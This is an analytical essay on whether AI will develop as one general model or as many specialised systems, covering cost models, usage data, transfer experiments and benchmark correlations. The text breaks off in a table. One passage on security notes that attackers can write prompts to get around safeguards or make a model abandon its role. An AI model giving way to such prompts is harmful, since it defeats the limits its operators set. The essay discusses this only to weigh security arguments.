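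The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Complexity also depends on the programming language used to measure it. Changing the language changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable languages. But if a language had chess built in as a single command, chess would count as simple and Deep Blue's score would rise.

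### Finite resources

Goldfeder and colleagues, who argue that AI must embrace specialisation, cite the no free lunch theorem against any definition of general AI that covers everything computable. This is a poor objection to Legg and Hutter's formula, which doesn't count all environments equally. Because the theorem is about learning algorithms, it also poses a problem for Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal, a system that can quickly learn any useful task. They avoid the problem by leaving out useless tasks, but supporters of general models can do the same.

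Their second argument doesn't need the theorem. If a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over all its tasks, the energy for each one shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows without limit. A system with the same energy that concentrates on a few tasks will therefore do better at them.

This does rule out excellence at infinitely many unrelated tasks. For a large but finite number of tasks, how well one system can do depends on how much the tasks share. Suppose a developer has 100 units of training effort for 1,000 tasks. If nothing carries over between tasks and the effort is divided equally, each task gets 0.1 units. If 90 units go into skills that every task uses, such as reading, and the other 10 are divided equally, each task benefits from 90.01 units. A specialist trained with the same 100 units may still be slightly better at its one task, but a developer selling software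 for only one task may not be able to afford 100 units.

### Negative transfer

Learning one task can also make a model worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues say this may happen because tasks compete for capacity in the network or because they pull the same weights in opposite directions during training.

A model with a single weight might do one task best when that weight is 1 and another when it is −1. Joint training might settle on 0, which suits neither. With a second weight, the model could keep a separate setting for each task, provided it could distinguish the tasks from their inputs. A larger network can therefore relieve some conflicts between tasks it can tell apart, but it takes more compute to run.

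Because negative transfer is possible, we can't assume that adding a task will always improve a model or at least do no harm. That possibility alone doesn't establish how often the harm occurs or how large it is. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a common structure can help each other. They cite Ruder's 2017 overview of multi-task learning as evidence of the harm, but it predates today's large language models, so it can't settle how much negative transfer occurs in them.

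### The difficulty of planning

Much of what people mean by "doing anything" is planning, and Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to worst-case results about it. In a classical planning problem, a set of yes-or-no facts describes the world, and each action changes some of them. With 100 such facts there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 10³⁰. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every problem of this kind in a reasonable time, and uncertainty about the effects of actions doesn't make planning easier. A specialised planner can avoid the worst cases by accepting only problems whose structure makes them easier to solve.

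This is Lighthill's combinatorial explosion in a more exact form. It gives good reason not to expect a planner that is both fast and correct on every problem, but a narrow field can contain very hard problems too. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a single well-defined task, and researchers have spent thousands of person-years on it. A general system also doesn't have to use one method for everything. It could recognise a routing problem and pass it to a routing program, or settle for a good plan instead of the best one. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that planning is often possible in practice, and claim only that there is no reason to expect broad planning to take little computation.

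### Mixture-of-experts models

Some general models divide the work among their parts. An ordinary network uses all its weights on every input. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router selects which of them process each piece of the input. If a layer has 64 experts of equal size and the router selects two, the layer does about a thirty-second of the computation it would do with all of them. The router is trained together with the rest of the model, and the experts need not correspond to subjects such as law or chemistry.

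Goldfeder and colleagues take the use of mixture-of-experts models as an admission that generality has limits, because these models get their breadth from specialised parts. The design is evidence that a broad model doesn't need to use all its weights on every input. But developers would have a reason to use experts even if tasks never interfered with one another. More weights can hold more knowledge, and the computation for each answer stays low if most of them are unused. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, whose work Goldfeder and colleagues cite, presented their version as an efficient way to reach a trillion weights.

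A mixture-of-experts model is still a single general model. Its experts share a router and usually several other layers, and none of them could do a whole job alone. A system can be general without every part working on every task, just as a general hospital can have a surgical department. Mixture-of-experts models are therefore better evidence of how to achieve generality than of its failure.

The same point weakens the best-known line in Goldfeder and colleagues' paper, that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. The two tasks have almost nothing in common. Predicting a protein's shape starts from a sequence of chemical units, while folding a shirt takes cameras, motors and a sense of how cloth behaves. Goldfeder and colleagues' example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system. They accept that developers will need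 to know less about proteins to build such a system as computing power grows, but they expect the system to keep benefiting from working on proteins alone.

The argument that a specialist will beat a general-purpose system with the same resources is probably right for tasks as different as predicting how proteins fold and folding laundry. It is much weaker for drafting and translating contracts, which require mostly the same skills. The argument also includes an exception for systems that recreate specialisation internally, through routing or separate modules. Under that exception, one AI could handle both proteins and laundry if it used different parts for each.

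## The cost of one general system compared with many specialised ones

A specialist may beat a general model with the same resources, but customers care about what each system costs for the work they need. Hanson's 1997 forecast rested on such costs. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, later described an economy of specialised AI in much more detail.

### Drexler's AI services

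*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI as a collection of services. Each service performs a limited task with limited time and resources, though it can still need wide knowledge. A superhuman translator, for example, would only translate, but would have to know a great deal about engineering, history and science. Some services would develop others, so if no existing service covered a task, they could train a new system or combine several old ones. Drexler counts such a collection as general AI even if no single service in it is general.

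He imagines a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of the space like a tile, and a broader service is a larger tile. To match tasks with services, software could represent each task and service as a list of numbers and pick the service whose numbers are closest to the task's. The online retailer Alibaba was already choosing among billions of products this way.

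Drexler expected each AI system to cover a fairly narrow range of tasks because of the division of labour. Companies employ chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers separately, since their fields have little to do with each other and different people can learn them in parallel. A chemical plant needs all of them, but the manager who coordinates them needs to know only a little of what each one knows. A single system that did everything would need the same divisions inside it, where nobody could see them. The AI systems built up to 2019 also supported his view, because different networks recognised faces, played Go and translated French.

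In his summary of the report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that services would come first, but expected a single system to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. In computer vision and language processing, networks trained on a whole task at once had beaten systems assembled from hand-designed parts. This is good evidence about how to build one service, but weaker evidence for merging unrelated services, because recognising a face, for example, is still a single task.

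### Lumpy tasks and lumpy innovation

Hanson addressed the dispute in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). Innovation is lumpy if progress comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones, so that one project might suddenly pull far ahead. Tasks are lumpy if one system has to handle a wide range of them because splitting the work would be too inefficient. Hanson had long argued that innovation is rarely very lumpy, and he read Drexler as making a similar argument about tasks.

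Economists study the same problem in firms and call it "make or buy". A company tends to make its own parts if they need close coordination with its main decisions, or if a contract with a supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise buying is usually more efficient. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few enormous firms, and most scholars now think they were wrong. Hanson suspected that people who expected one enormous AI were repeating that mistake. He added that beginning programmers also underestimate how hard it is to build large programs without much internal structure.

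The critics he quotes give reasons to expect large, general systems. Peter McCluskey uses the example of a cure for cancer, which may arrive hours or months later if people have to divide the project into narrow goals and check each one instead of giving it to a single system. Another critic argues that unifying services would be more efficient if many of them need similar faculties.

The argument about shared faculties has no close parallel among firms. If two companies both need people who can read and write, each has to hire its own, and someone has to teach each of them. Developers can copy a trained model, as Broderick argued about software in 1997.

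### One large training cost or many small ones

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett replied to Drexler, arguing mainly that many tasks can share the cost of training. Drexler's 2019 report had given him the impression, perhaps unintentionally, that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task, using as little computing as possible. He thought this made sense with the tiny training budgets of 2018, but would be extremely wasteful once adequate performance took around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers instead pretrain one model on broad data and adapt it to each task at little extra cost. Drexler had mentioned that developers could fine-tune an existing service for a neighbouring task, but Barnett argued that one model could be the starting point for almost all tasks.

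Let *N* be the number of tasks, *S* the cost of training one specialist from scratch, *G* the cost of training a general model, and *A* the cost of adapting the general model to one task. The training costs are

Specialists: N × S

General model: G + N × A

As long as *A* is less than *S*, the general model is cheaper when *N* is greater than G / (S − A).

In Barnett's hypothetical example, each specialist costs $1 trillion, the general model costs $999 billion, and each adaptation costs $1 billion.

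| Tasks | Specialists | General model with adaptations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

For one task, a general model and a specialised one cost the same. For ten, the general model costs about a tenth as much, because each task after the first adds $1 billion instead of $1 trillion. Barnett concluded that automation could go very quickly from covering almost nothing to almost everything. This would be one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson expected.

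The example depends on a specialist costing about as much as the general model, which would be true if nearly everything a specialist has to learn is also useful for other tasks. If a specialist cost only $10 billion and the other figures stayed the same, the general model would break even at 111 tasks. For a task that has little in common with the general model's training, *A* might be close to *S*, so sharing the general model would save almost nothing.

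Developers also don't pay *G* all at once. Barnett noted that GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 more general than GPT-3. Developers can earn money from the tasks each generation already does, which helps pay for the next. One model can therefore cover a great many tasks even if innovation comes in small steps, with its successor covering somewhat more. In that case Hanson would be right about the pace of progress, but each system would cover more tasks than Drexler expected.

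### Running costs

Barnett expects some specialisation mainly because of running costs. A large general model does more computation for each answer than a small specialised one. He thought a job such as running a company might need so much breadth that a smaller model would be a false economy, but that translation probably needed far less.

Let *U* be the number of times somebody uses the system for each task, and let *g* and *s* be the costs per use of the general model and a specialist. The full costs are

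Specialists: N × (S + U × s)

General model: G + N × (A + U × g)

The specialists are cheaper overall when

U × (g − s) > S − A − G/N

With ten of Barnett's tasks, the right-hand side is $899.1 billion. If the general model costs one cent more per use, the specialised models become cheaper overall only after each task has been done about 90 trillion times. To reach that number in a year, everyone on Earth would have to use AI for each task about thirty times a day.

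Real firms face much lower costs, because they can adapt an existing small model instead of training one from scratch. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) gives the average prices that customers paid on OpenRouter, a platform that connects developers to hundreds of language models. A million tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $1.94 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and about $0.05 with Qwen 2 7B, a small model with published weights. At those prices, the average request in late 2025, about 5,400 tokens long, would cost about 1.05 cents with Claude and 0.03 cents with Qwen.

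Suppose a firm spends $100,000 fine-tuning and testing the small model for one job. It saves about a cent per request, so it recovers the money after roughly ten million requests. That takes 2.7 years at 10,000 requests a day, or ten days at a million a day.

This calculation assumes that both models do the job equally well. If the small model makes one extra mistake in every hundred requests, and each mistake costs $2 of an employee's time to fix, the mistakes add two cents per request, which cancels the saving.

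A wait of 2.7 years also leaves plenty of time for a better general model to appear. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) gives the example of BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights that the financial-data company Bloomberg trained mainly on its own financial material. It was more accurate on financial tasks than general models such as GPT-3, but GPT-4, also a general model, soon outperformed it on those tasks.

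### Specialists made from general models

A developer can also use a general model to make cheap specialised models. The simplest method is to fine-tune a small pretrained model on examples of the job. Because the model already handles language, it needs far fewer examples than a network trained from scratch, but someone still has to supply the correct answer for each example.

In distillation, a stronger model supplies the training labels for a smaller one. A firm that wants to sort customers' emails could have a large model label 100,000 old ones, check a sample by hand, and train a small model to give the same labels. The small model learns more from each email if the firm can also train it on the large model's probabilities. A result of 70% "refund", 25% "complaint" and 5% "delivery" shows that the email is a borderline case, which the label "refund" alone does not. The small model is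 cheap to run because it has fewer weights. However, it tends to copy the large model's mistakes, and it may do badly on emails unlike those in its training.

Routing leaves the models unchanged and sends each request to the cheapest one likely to handle it well. At the prices above, a firm that sends four fifths of its requests to Qwen and the rest to Claude pays an average of 0.23 cents per request, 78% less than if it used Claude for everything. However, the router has to choose a model before any of them has answered. Developers can train it on past requests for which they know how well each model did. *Lookahead Routing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a router trained on quality scores that a separate model gave to responses. The models it could choose from included chat models with 8 to 34 billion weights and a slightly smaller model for programming.

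Routing is close to Drexler's scheme for matching tasks to services, although most of those candidates are themselves general models.

Once somebody has paid for the general model, the cost of training a specialist from scratch no longer matters. Let *D* be the cost of developing a small specialist from existing models. It is worth making if

U × (g − s) > D

Common tasks can easily meet this condition, but rare tasks may never meet it, even if a specialist would be much cheaper to run, because the savings from so few uses would not cover the cost of developing one. The economic case for general models is therefore strongest for the huge number of tasks that each come up only occasionally.

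### What developers and firms use

Aubakirova and colleagues analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Among models with published weights, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share to larger ones. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 38 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, yet customers used it about 9,000 times as much.

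Price may matter more than these figures suggest, because the cheapest models are also weaker. Many firms also run small models on their own machines, where OpenRouter can't measure their use, so total use of small models may have grown. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenRouter's business depends on customers wanting access to many models, so the paper's conclusion that no single model will dominate should be treated with caution. The shift from small models to larger ones doesn't obviously serve that interest.

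Customers often used general models for a fairly narrow range of work. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's models, while role-play made up over half of the use of models with published weights. Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI aimed at programmers, was the most used of the models that reason step by step before answering. A model can therefore succeed by concentrating on one field if that field is large enough, as programming is. Programming grew from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November.

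*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams using or trialling AI agents, and a survey of developers of 86 other such systems. Fourteen of the 20 teams used existing models without changing their weights, and 17 used models whose developers keep the weights private. Teams said that running costs were negligible compared with the pay of the doctors or senior engineers whose time the agents saved. They also found that written instructions carried over to newer models better than fine-tuning did. In terms of the formula, a firm that fine-tunes pays *A* again with every new general model.

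One of the exceptions was a team with a very large volume of work. It fine-tuned an open model for infrastructure maintenance and ran it on chips the company already owned, as the formula predicts.

In the survey, 59% of the systems used more than one model. Some of the interviewed teams sent simple steps to cheaper models, and others combined a general model with a specialised one for speech or chemistry. But some teams kept an old model only because the new one broke part of their software, so a count of models overstates how much specialisation there is.

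Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and studied only agents built on language models, so their results can't be used to estimate how many firms use older kinds of specialised system. Hasan and colleagues give fraud detection and credit scoring as typical examples of such systems, in which a small program often does one job very accurately. These systems process numbers instead of text, so they don't appear in OpenRouter's data either. There is good evidence that general models have taken over much of the new work with language and code, but it doesn't show how much they have replaced older specialised systems.

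Adapting a model also involves a good deal of work that doesn't change its weights. At the bank Morgan Stanley, a tool called Debrief turns a client meeting into a summary, a draft email and updated records in about forty seconds. According to Hasan and colleagues, it relies on data pipelines that meet regulations, procedures for managing risk and a group that oversees the whole system. A specialised summariser would need most of this too, which reduces the share of the total cost that a cheaper model can save.

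### Drexler's later view

When Drexler revisited his report in 2023, he conceded that language models had developed very differently from anything he anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single technology could now translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He said this significantly weakened, but did not refute, his argument that putting broad abilities into one system makes it more complex. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed.

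He still believed his abstract model fitted well. Developers were using fine-tuning and instructions to give general models particular roles, and he expected the best products to combine several models even for language tasks. On this view, general models make specialised systems easier to build.

The evidence from OpenRouter and the interviews fits this revised forecast better than the original. But little of the original specialist forecast remains in the revision, because one trained model that can fill ten specialised roles is general-purpose software.

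### Whether specialisation is desirable

Some researchers would prefer specialised systems even if general ones were cheaper. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks. They don't think the usual complaint about specialisation, that narrow, repetitive work harms people, applies to algorithms.

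Their main argument is about security. A general model needs very varied training data, usually from the web, and this variety makes harmful examples harder to spot. Models that accept longer inputs also give attackers more room to write prompts that get around safeguards. Engineers can define and test a narrow component more thoroughly. SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of any piece of data, has only one job, and researchers have studied it for decades. Engineers can also give a narrow component only the access it needs. A translation program doesn't need a webcam or a user's files, and without access to them, an attacker who takes over the program can do less damage.

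El-Mhamdi and colleagues also appeal to the economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, in which a less capable producer is still useful if it concentrates on what it does least badly. The theory depends on the better producer having limited time. A developer can copy a general model at almost no cost, but the chips that run it are limited, so the theory supports using small models for easy requests. It gives little reason to train every small model from scratch.

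They take seriously a statistical argument on the other side, known as Stein's paradox. Suppose someone measures three unrelated quantities, each with a typical random error of 1, and gets 2, 1 and 2. The obvious estimates are the measurements themselves. The alternative is to multiply all three by 1 − 1/(2² + 1² + 2²), or 8/9, which gives about 1.78, 0.89 and 1.78. If the errors follow a bell curve, this rule has a smaller total squared error on average, whatever the true values are. Pooling can therefore help even when the quantities are unrelated.

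El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the result leaves out the cost of computing and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. The guarantee is also limited to the total error. Any one of the three estimates may get worse, so a customer who cares about a single task can't rely on it.

A better reply to their case is that, by their own definition, a firm can build a specialised system around a general model. They call a system specialised if users can ask it for only a few things, so a firm could offer only translation and withhold the model's access to files and the internet. Drexler likewise argued that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still do a narrow job. Firms can therefore get most of the benefits of limited access without narrow training.

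However, restricting a general model in this way doesn't remove harmful data from its training, and a clever prompt may still get it to abandon its role. Barnett pointed out that services built from the same model can also share its flaws. This matters for Drexler's original proposal, which relied on independent systems to check one another's work. Ten services adapted from one model may all miss the same error, while a specialised system with separate training data is more likely to catch it. A hospital might pay extra for that independence, but a shop that sorts customers' emails probably wouldn't.

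## How one model comes to handle many kinds of task

One model can be the basis for ten services because of what its weights hold, most of which comes from pretraining. In OpenAI's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says that techniques for particular abilities mostly draw out what a model already has from learning to predict a very large body of data, even though AI may look from afar like a collection of such techniques.

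### Predicting the next word

Pretraining runs through a huge collection of books, web pages, programs and other text. At each position the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and training shifts the weights to make the actual one more likely. The measure of error, called the loss, is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Here *T* is the number of tokens to predict, x_t is the actual token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the network gave it based on all the tokens before it. Suppose the text is "Paris is in France" and the network already has the first word. It gives "is" a probability of 0.25, "in" 0.5 and "France" 0.8. The negative logarithms are 1.386, 0.693 and 0.223, so the loss is their average, 0.768. If a training step raises the probability of "France" to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.728.

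Perplexity is e^L, which is 2.15 for the first set of probabilities. The network's predictions are therefore as uncertain, on average, as a random choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

Predicting different texts takes different skills, although the formula doesn't specify any of them. After "17 × 24 =", a network can reliably give a high probability to 408 only if it can multiply. To continue a half-finished French translation of an English sentence, it needs to know both languages. To predict the moves in a chess game, it needs to know at least the rules. The network uses the same weights for all of these texts, so learning anything useful in many places, such as grammar or keeping track of who did what, lowers the loss a great deal.

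Learning a rare skill lowers a model's average loss very little. If one token in a million is the answer to a multiplication, and training raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9, the average loss falls by only about 0.000002. A model can therefore gain a large new ability while its loss barely improves, and it is impossible to tell from the loss alone which ability it gained.

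Pachocki describes OpenAI's models gaining new kinds of ability as their loss fell. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to settle open mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI calculated these figures on its own internal code, yet they also track progress in conversation and mathematics.

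### Learning from the input

A pretrained model can also pick up a task from its current input. If the input is "sea: mer, bread: pain, dog:", a capable model will continue with "chien", although nobody has asked for a translation. This is called in-context learning, which Pachocki dates to GPT-3. The input changes the intermediate numbers that the network computes, but not its weights.

Attention is the step in a transformer that makes this possible. The network represents each token as a list of numbers. At each position, it scores how relevant every earlier position is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in information from the earlier positions in proportion to their weights.

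Two such steps are enough to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose "sea mer" occurs early in a text and "sea" occurs again later. In the first step, the model records at the position of "mer" that "sea" came just before it. In the second, at the later "sea", the model searches for positions that followed an earlier "sea", finds "mer", and makes it the likely next token. "Dog" is harder because it has not occurred before. The model has to recognise from the examples that this is a list of French translations and combine that with the French word for dog, which is stored in its weights.

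Pretraining favours the ability to learn from examples in the input because documents often contain glossaries, tables and repeated names. A model that uses the earlier parts of a document to predict the later parts gets a lower loss. But the model can use what it learns this way only while the examples remain in the input.

### Instructions, rewards and tools

A pretrained model continues text, which isn't the same as doing what someone asks. Given "Name three rivers in Spain", it may add "Name three rivers in France", as an exam paper would. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on requests paired with good responses. The loss formula stays the same, though it usually counts only the response tokens. This training adjusts the weights so that the model answers requests instead of extending them. The examples don't need to cover every subject, because the model already learned facts and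 grammar in pretraining. A model fine-tuned to summarise news articles, for example, can usually summarise a lease too.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way of scoring attempts, but no example solutions. In a common version, the model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, and a checker gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four attempts are right, the average is 0.25. The algorithm makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely, because they scored 0.75 above average, and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 fail, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore depends on earlier training to make the model succeed at least occasionally.

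Essays and conversations have no such checker, so developers can use a reward model, a second network that estimates how highly people would rate a response. For tasks that take many steps, they build environments where the model acts, observes the result and acts again, such as a game or a simulated office computer. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on 100 games with different rules. Within 100 training steps, its average score on new instances of those games rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1.

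Tools extend what a model can do without changing its weights, although developers often train models to use them well. The harness, the software around the model, describes the available tools in the input. The model then writes a request, such as a short program that multiplies two nine-digit numbers. The harness runs the program and adds the result to the input, and the model continues. A model that can write programs can therefore use a universal computer for any calculation it can describe correctly.

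The harness can greatly affect a model's performance even when it offers no extra tools. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol play Craftax, a long survival game. The model earned an average of 11.4% of the maximum reward when the harness drew the map as a grid of text symbols, 3.7% when it supplied images, and 0.3% when it passed on the game's own text description. Each average covers only five games, but the gap between the two text formats is very large, given that the model's weights and instructions were the same. A human player who understood the game would probably lose less from a change of format.

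### Many narrow skills in one model?

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the model is general. On this view, the model is a large collection of narrow skills, and storing them in one file does not make them general.

A user may want any of a hundred kinds of document on any of a thousand subjects in any of fifty languages. A model with a completely separate skill for each combination would need five million skills. A model that learns the kinds of document, subjects and languages separately and can combine them needs only 1,150 parts. Models can usually handle odd combinations, which suggests that they reuse parts but doesn't show how widely each part is shared.

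Transfer experiments can test more directly whether a model's skills are separate or overlap. If they are separate, training the model on mathematics should leave its other abilities unchanged or make them worse, which is called negative transfer. If they overlap a lot, its other abilities should improve.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models that developers had trained to reason. Most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other subjects. The training method seemed to matter most, so the researchers trained the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone in two ways. One version learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and the other by distillation, imitating a larger model's worked solutions.

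Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a programming test from 29.7% to 40.6% and on graduate-level science questions from 42.6% to 57.7%. Its score on a test of following precise instructions rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%. The distilled version, which was trained to imitate long reasoning, also improved at science, but it fell to 21.9% in programming and 42.3% in following instructions. A likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so less needs to change. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning altered the network's internal signals less than distillation did, and that the words whose probability shifted most were often logical ones, such as "but" and "so".

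A year later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), using reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. Their results were less clear-cut. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
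| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Use of tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen got better at planning and worse at using tools, while Gemma did the opposite. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not, which may explain some of the difference. Adding 5,000 programming problems raised Qwen's score in competition mathematics further, to 46.2%, but made it slightly worse still at using tools and following instructions.

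To find out why, Cheng and colleagues compared how Qwen approached 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In one programming problem, which involves finding places where two patterns occur close together, all 16 of the original model's attempts compared every pair of places. After training on mathematics, 11 of 16 used binary search, a much faster method that repeatedly halves the list being searched. They argue that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model picks each strategy. Performance on another task improves if the strategies that training favours also work there, and declines if the task needs one that training has made rare.

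This would also explain why training helped Qwen on AIME 2024 when it had one attempt at each problem but hurt it when it had many. Training raised the share of problems Qwen solved in a single attempt from 16% to 33%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 90% at least once, and the trained model solved 83%. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the original model almost never solved, training helped with both one attempt and 1,024.

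Some of the reported gains and losses probably reflect how the models were tested rather than changes in their ability. The same Qwen model scored 10.7% on the planning test in the first study and 54.3% in the second, before either team had trained it, so scores must depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions and read the answers. In the second study, both distilled models scored 0.0% on a test of spotting false statements. Guessing yes or no would get about half right, so the models had most likely stopped answering in the format the scoring software expected.

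Other experiments also show that skills transfer between tasks, but more in some directions than in others. *GlyphBench* includes a test of 3,100 reasoning problems outside the games. The small model solved 56.0% of them before training, 63.5% after training on games, 62.3% after training on mathematics and 59.0% after training on code. The mathematics and code sets had only 100 problems each, and changes on harder tests of mathematics and software engineering were inconclusive. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, scored by a reward model, improves mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics does, but training with a checker does much less for open-ended writing.

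In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to pick the best of several candidate answers, and practice on mathematics helped with code much more than practice on code helped with mathematics. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that gains outside mathematics were limited and that the largest models tested, with 14 billion weights, got worse at a logic puzzle.

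Training on mathematics or games can improve programming and other kinds of reasoning, so these skills are not entirely separate. But there is little evidence in these results of a single reasoning ability that improves performance on every task. The results come from small models given one kind of extra training, whereas the leading laboratories train much larger models on many kinds at once.

### Scores that rise together

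Results from those larger models look more unified. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, rank the models tested on them. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories, so a model that ranks high in mathematics usually ranks high in programming too.

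The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this pattern into a single scale. It borrows a method from educational testing that can compare pupils who sat different exams. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, the method places models and benchmarks on the same numerical scale. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α_b is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the available results, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) gets 130 and GPT-5 (2025) gets 150.

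The index can therefore compare models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests. But it assumes from the start that ability has a single dimension. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field.

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined how much a single dimension leaves out. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores with estimates from the five most similar cases. It then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

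The first component accounted for about half of the variation. All the weights that Epoch AI lists for it are positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest mathematics test to 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science, so a model scores high on it by being good at nearly everything. Only one other component stood out from what random data would produce, and it was borderline. It gave positive weights to tests of operating computers and doing office work, and negative weights to tests of understanding video and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were from OpenAI, which is why the component was called "Claudiness".

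Half of the variation is a lot for one number to explain across such different tests, though the other half remains unexplained and some of that is noise. The explained share may actually be lower, because estimating missing scores from similar cases tends to make the data look more regular than they are.

### Training for every benchmark at once

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

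Correlations can't easily distinguish the two. Suppose mathematics and programming had nothing in common, but every developer spent enough to gain ten points a year in each. Models from 2022 would be worse at both than models from 2026, and the two scores would correlate almost perfectly across all the models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* similarly warns that comparing models from different years pushes correlations up.

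There is plenty of evidence that developers work on a wide range of abilities. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes progress on benchmarks partly to the billions of dollars paid to doctors and other experts to write questions and example answers for the abilities being tested. Epoch AI also counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer use, and that focus did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

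Pretraining provides a partial test because it improves prediction in general and isn't targeted at particular benchmarks. IT之家's Chinese-language news article *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, compared pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
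| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

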